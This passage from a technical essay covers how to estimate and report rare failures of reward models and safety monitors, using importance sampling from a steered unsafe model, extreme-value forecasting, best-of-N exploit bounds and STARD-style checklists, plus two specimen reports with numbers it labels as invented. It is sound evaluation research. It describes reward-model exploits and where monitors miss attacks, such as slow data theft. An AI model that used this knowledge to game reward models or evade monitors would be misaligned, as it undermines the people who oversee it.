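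The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of prompts, because responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. When N = K, each prompt contributes only its top-scoring response. Labeling only the top of the pool doesn't reveal how many good responses the reward model scored too low. The results apply only to the policy that generated the pool.

### Oversampling and reweighting

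To estimate rates for the whole population, a tester can label a larger share of high-scoring items than of low-scoring ones, then weight each label by the number of items it represents. The estimates are precise for the high-scoring items, which have many labels, but not for the low-scoring ones.

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a million items. Reviewers label 500 of the flagged items and find 200 harmful, so about 400 of the 1,000 are harmful. They also label 500 of the 999,000 unflagged items and find none harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the unflagged items, or about 6,000, could still be harmful. Precision is close to 40%, but sensitivity could be anything from 6% to 100%.

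Another form of reweighting makes the rare event itself more common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to a particular request. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled k responses from that version, and corrected for the difference:

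estimated probability = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

For each response xᵢ, h is 1 if a judge considers it harmful and 0 otherwise, p is its probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original model's responses is harmful, compared with 1 in 10 of the unsafe version's, and every harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones. A sample of 500 from the unsafe version would contain about 50, each with a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate would be 50/(1,000 × 500), or 1 in 10,000.

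Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. For most requests, the estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Testing only one response per request can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 ordinary samples.

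The estimate is unbiased only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the original can. The researchers ensure this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version's. A sample of 500 may still miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version seldom produces, which usually makes the estimate too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that almost never marks a harmless response as harmful. If the true rate of harm is one in 10,000, a judge that makes this mistake once in 1,000 times could produce false positives that far outnumber the real harms. Even innocent rewording of a request sometimes changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude.

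Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without using an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift the sampling effort to unfinished responses whose internal activations suggest that the rare event is more likely. On safety-related tasks, their estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from direct sampling.

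Both methods estimate how often a policy does something rare. A tester could use them on a reward model by defining the rare event as a bad response that the model scores above some threshold, though neither group tried this.

### Deliberate search

A tester can search for bad responses that score highly instead of waiting for one to appear. Finding one proves that the reward model has an exploit, but it doesn't show how often a policy would produce that response. For example, the token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling was far too improbable to matter in ordinary sampling. A failed search proves little, because it covers only a tiny part of the possible responses.

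A trial run of reinforcement learning also searches the kinds of responses that the real training run will explore, so the highest-scoring responses from its later checkpoints are good candidates for labeling.

### Fitting an extreme-value distribution

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest of many random values behaves. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it to predict how bad the worst query among tens of thousands would be from a test of at most 1,000. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model's response would show an unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted each p to −log(−log p), then fitted a straight line relating each of the ten highest values to the logarithm of the share of queries with higher values.

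The forecast extends this line, which assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

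The forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the converted values was too low 72% of the time. The average error of the better method was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues warn that a fit to ten values is sensitive to which queries happen to be tested. They also assume that future queries follow the same distribution as the tested ones.

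For reward models, Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of bad responses that score above a threshold s against s. If the errors are normally distributed, the curve falls more and more steeply. With exponential tails it approaches a straight line, and with heavy tails it flattens out. Unlike AUC, the plot can therefore indicate whether selecting for higher scores is likely to keep helping. But it covers only the range of scores in the sample, so it can miss a rare heavy-tailed component that appears only at higher scores.

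### How far the results of a pool extend

Gui and colleagues proved that good best-of-N results up to the pool size K do not rule out a decline at larger N. By their bound, a hidden defect that affects one response out of 25,600 can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point at any N up to 256, which is within the error of most tests and therefore easy to miss.

This bound and the rule of three together show roughly how large a test must be. If M independent responses contain no exploits, we can be 95% confident that exploits make up at most 3/M of all responses. Best-of-N then returns an exploit at most 3N/M of the time. To keep that below 5%, M must be at least 60 times N, or about 3,800 responses for N = 64 and 61,000 for N = 1,024.

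Reinforcement learning has no comparable guide, because a trained policy may produce responses that the starting policy would almost never produce. A developer can only report the range of KL divergence over which someone has checked the trained policy's responses.

### What STARD requires

Medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting the accuracy of tests since 2003. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, give the current version, which has 30 items. Its name stands for Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy. These are the items most relevant to rare errors, with equivalents for reward models and monitors:

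| STARD 2015 item | Equivalent for a reward model or monitor |
|---|---|
| Intended use and role of the test | Selection, training, alarms or filtering |
| How and where the researchers found participants | Source of the prompts and responses, such as real traffic or a curated set |
| Reference standard, and whether its assessors knew the test results | Source of the labels, and whether labelers saw the scores |
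| Cut-off, its rationale, and whether it was pre-specified | Threshold or share of top scores, and when the tester chose it |
| Intended sample size and how it was determined | Number of negatives needed for the target error rate |
| Severity of disease and alternative diagnoses | Kinds of attack, and harmless items that resemble attacks |
| Cross-tabulation or distribution of the results | Counts at the threshold, or all scores with their labels |
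| Estimates with their precision | Each measure with its confidence interval |

STARD requires researchers to disclose whether they fixed the threshold in advance, but it does not require them to fix it in advance. Disclosure matters because researchers who choose the threshold that gives the best result on their own data risk overestimating the test's accuracy, as *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a dentistry guideline, explains.

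Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues extended the list to AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). Their checklist has 40 items and keeps the wording on cut-offs. Researchers must also describe who annotated the data and any analysis of the system's errors, and say whether the cases are distributed as they would be among the intended users. If they test on outside data, they must assess how it differs from the development data.

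Neither list requires a tail measure. A study can satisfy the item on accuracy by reporting only an AUC, but readers can then calculate a more useful measure from the cross-tabulation or distribution of results.

Medical studies often fall short of these standards. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed 13 studies. Three had not fixed the AI system's threshold in advance, and only seven had checked a cancer registry for women whose screening result was negative. Without that check, researchers can't count the cancers that screening missed. Similarly, an operator who reviews only the items that a monitor flags can't count the ones it missed.

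### Current reporting practice

Gui and colleagues say that reward models are graded by preference accuracy, calibration or average margin. None of these metrics has a threshold or a stated N, so a developer cannot use them to predict how much optimization the reward model will withstand. Preference Proxy Evaluations comes closer to STARD because it includes best-of-N results up to N = 32 and because Frick and colleagues published the responses with their correctness labels.

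Reports on monitors vary more. Bajwa and Poesio used AUC with a bootstrap interval as their main metric because they saw no threshold that would be comparable across kinds of probe. They described their cases in detail, but one of their test sets had only 54 examples, half of them honest. Even with no false positives on 27 honest examples, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10%. They added a second set with 371 honest examples, which would lower that upper bound to 0.8%.

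Some of the monitor studies described earlier already meet several of STARD's requirements. For example, Gao set requirements in advance, and Tehabsim and colleagues reported results for each family of attacks.

Developers have also published some of these details. Google DeepMind reported error rates for several kinds of prompt, and Anthropic reported its filters' refusal rate on real traffic. The refusal rate can put an upper limit on the number of false alarms, but it gives no information about the attacks that got through.

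### Two specimen reports

The following report is for a reward model that picks the best of several answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Reward model (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Best-of-N with one named policy, N up to 64 |
| Case mix | 600 new prompts: 300 mathematics, 150 science, 150 programming; 256 responses to each |
| Labels | Automatic checks; people rechecked 400 top-scoring responses and found 6 wrong labels (1.5%, interval 0.6–3.2%) |
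| Pairwise accuracy | 79% (77–81%) |
| Tail measure, chosen in advance | 68% of the top four responses per prompt are correct (64–72%), compared with 50% of all responses |
| Accuracy of best-of-N | 66% at N = 16, 69% at N = 64, 67% at N = 256 (each ±4 points) |
| Range covered | N up to 256, a KL divergence of at most 4.5 nats; no reinforcement learning |
| Worst subgroup | Programming: 41% of the top four are correct, compared with 48% of all responses (difference −7 points, −13 to −1); best N is 8 |
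| Deliberate search | Found two bad responses that outscored the whole pool |

Pairwise accuracy and the overall tail measure would both support using N = 64. But the result for the worst subgroup shows that the developer should use a smaller N for programming, or a different reward model. The intervals treat each prompt as one observation, because treating all 153,600 responses as independent would make the intervals much too narrow.

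The second report, also with invented numbers, is for a monitor that alerts human reviewers, who can handle 100 false alarms a day. There are about 100,000 harmless sessions a day, so the false-positive rate must not exceed 0.1%.

| Item | Monitor (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Alarms about agents' sessions; not for use as a training penalty |
| Threshold | Set on August traffic, tested on September traffic |
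| Case mix | 30,000 sessions from real traffic, including 2,000 of legitimate security work; 800 staged attacks of five kinds |
| Labels | Two reviewers read all 20 flagged sessions from real traffic; 2 were harmful and no longer count as false alarms |
| AUC | 0.985 (0.980–0.990) |
| False-positive rate at the threshold | 18 of 30,000, or 0.06% (0.04–0.09%) |
| Tail measure: sensitivity at the threshold | 568 of 800, or 71% (68–74%) |
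| Precision | 11% if one session in 10,000 is harmful |
| Worst subgroup, attacks | Slow theft of data: 9 of 60 caught, or 15% (7–27%) |
| Worst subgroup, harmless sessions | Security work: 12 of 2,000 flagged, or 0.6% (0.3–1.0%) |
| Optimization covered | None; the attackers did not know about the monitor |

The upper end of the false-positive interval matters more than the estimate. It corresponds to about 95 false alarms a day, just within what the reviewers can handle. The last row gives the equivalent of the N or KL range. A developer who later subtracted this monitor's score from a training reward would need a new test.

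### Cost

Testing on this scale need not be expensive, because scoring an item costs little and people need to read only some of the items. In the monitor report, the tester scored 30,000 sessions from real traffic and the reviewers read 20. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, only about three of the 30,000 are, so counting the unread sessions as harmless hardly changes the false-positive rate. Most of the cost comes from the staged attacks, because somebody has to create each one.

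Human labeling is harder to avoid for a reward model that scores open-ended writing, because no automatic check exists. Labeling the top four responses to each of 600 prompts would take 2,400 human judgments, which a developer could manage. Showing that exploits are rare enough for best-of-1,024 would take 61,000, which is much harder. A developer who can't collect that many can still report the upper bound that the available data support. A statement such as "no exploits in 600 responses, so the exploit rate could be as high as 0.5%" takes little work and is more informative than an accuracy of 79% on its own.

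### Tuning to the tail measure

Developers may also optimize for the tail measure they report. Kim and colleagues warned against designing benchmarks to match one measure of overoptimization too closely. A fixed public set of high-scoring bad responses would be especially easy to exploit, because a developer could train the reward model to give those responses low scores without fixing the weakness that caused the high ones.

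A tester can reduce this risk by drawing a new pool for every reward model. Retraining changes which responses get the highest scores, so the tester labels the new top responses. The prompts should also be new to the developer.

Reporting the best of several models can also inflate the result, even when the choice is honest. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good reward models and measures each with a standard error of two percentage points. The best result will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Tail measures have larger standard errors than AUC, as Parodi and colleagues' comparisons of partial AUC suggest, so selection inflates them more. Measuring the chosen reward model again on new prompts removes the bias.

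A developer can also improve one end of the ROC curve while making the other worse, as the scorer with b = 0.5 illustrates. If the report gives the intended use, the AUC and the full distribution of scores alongside the tail measure, readers can see what the developer gave up.
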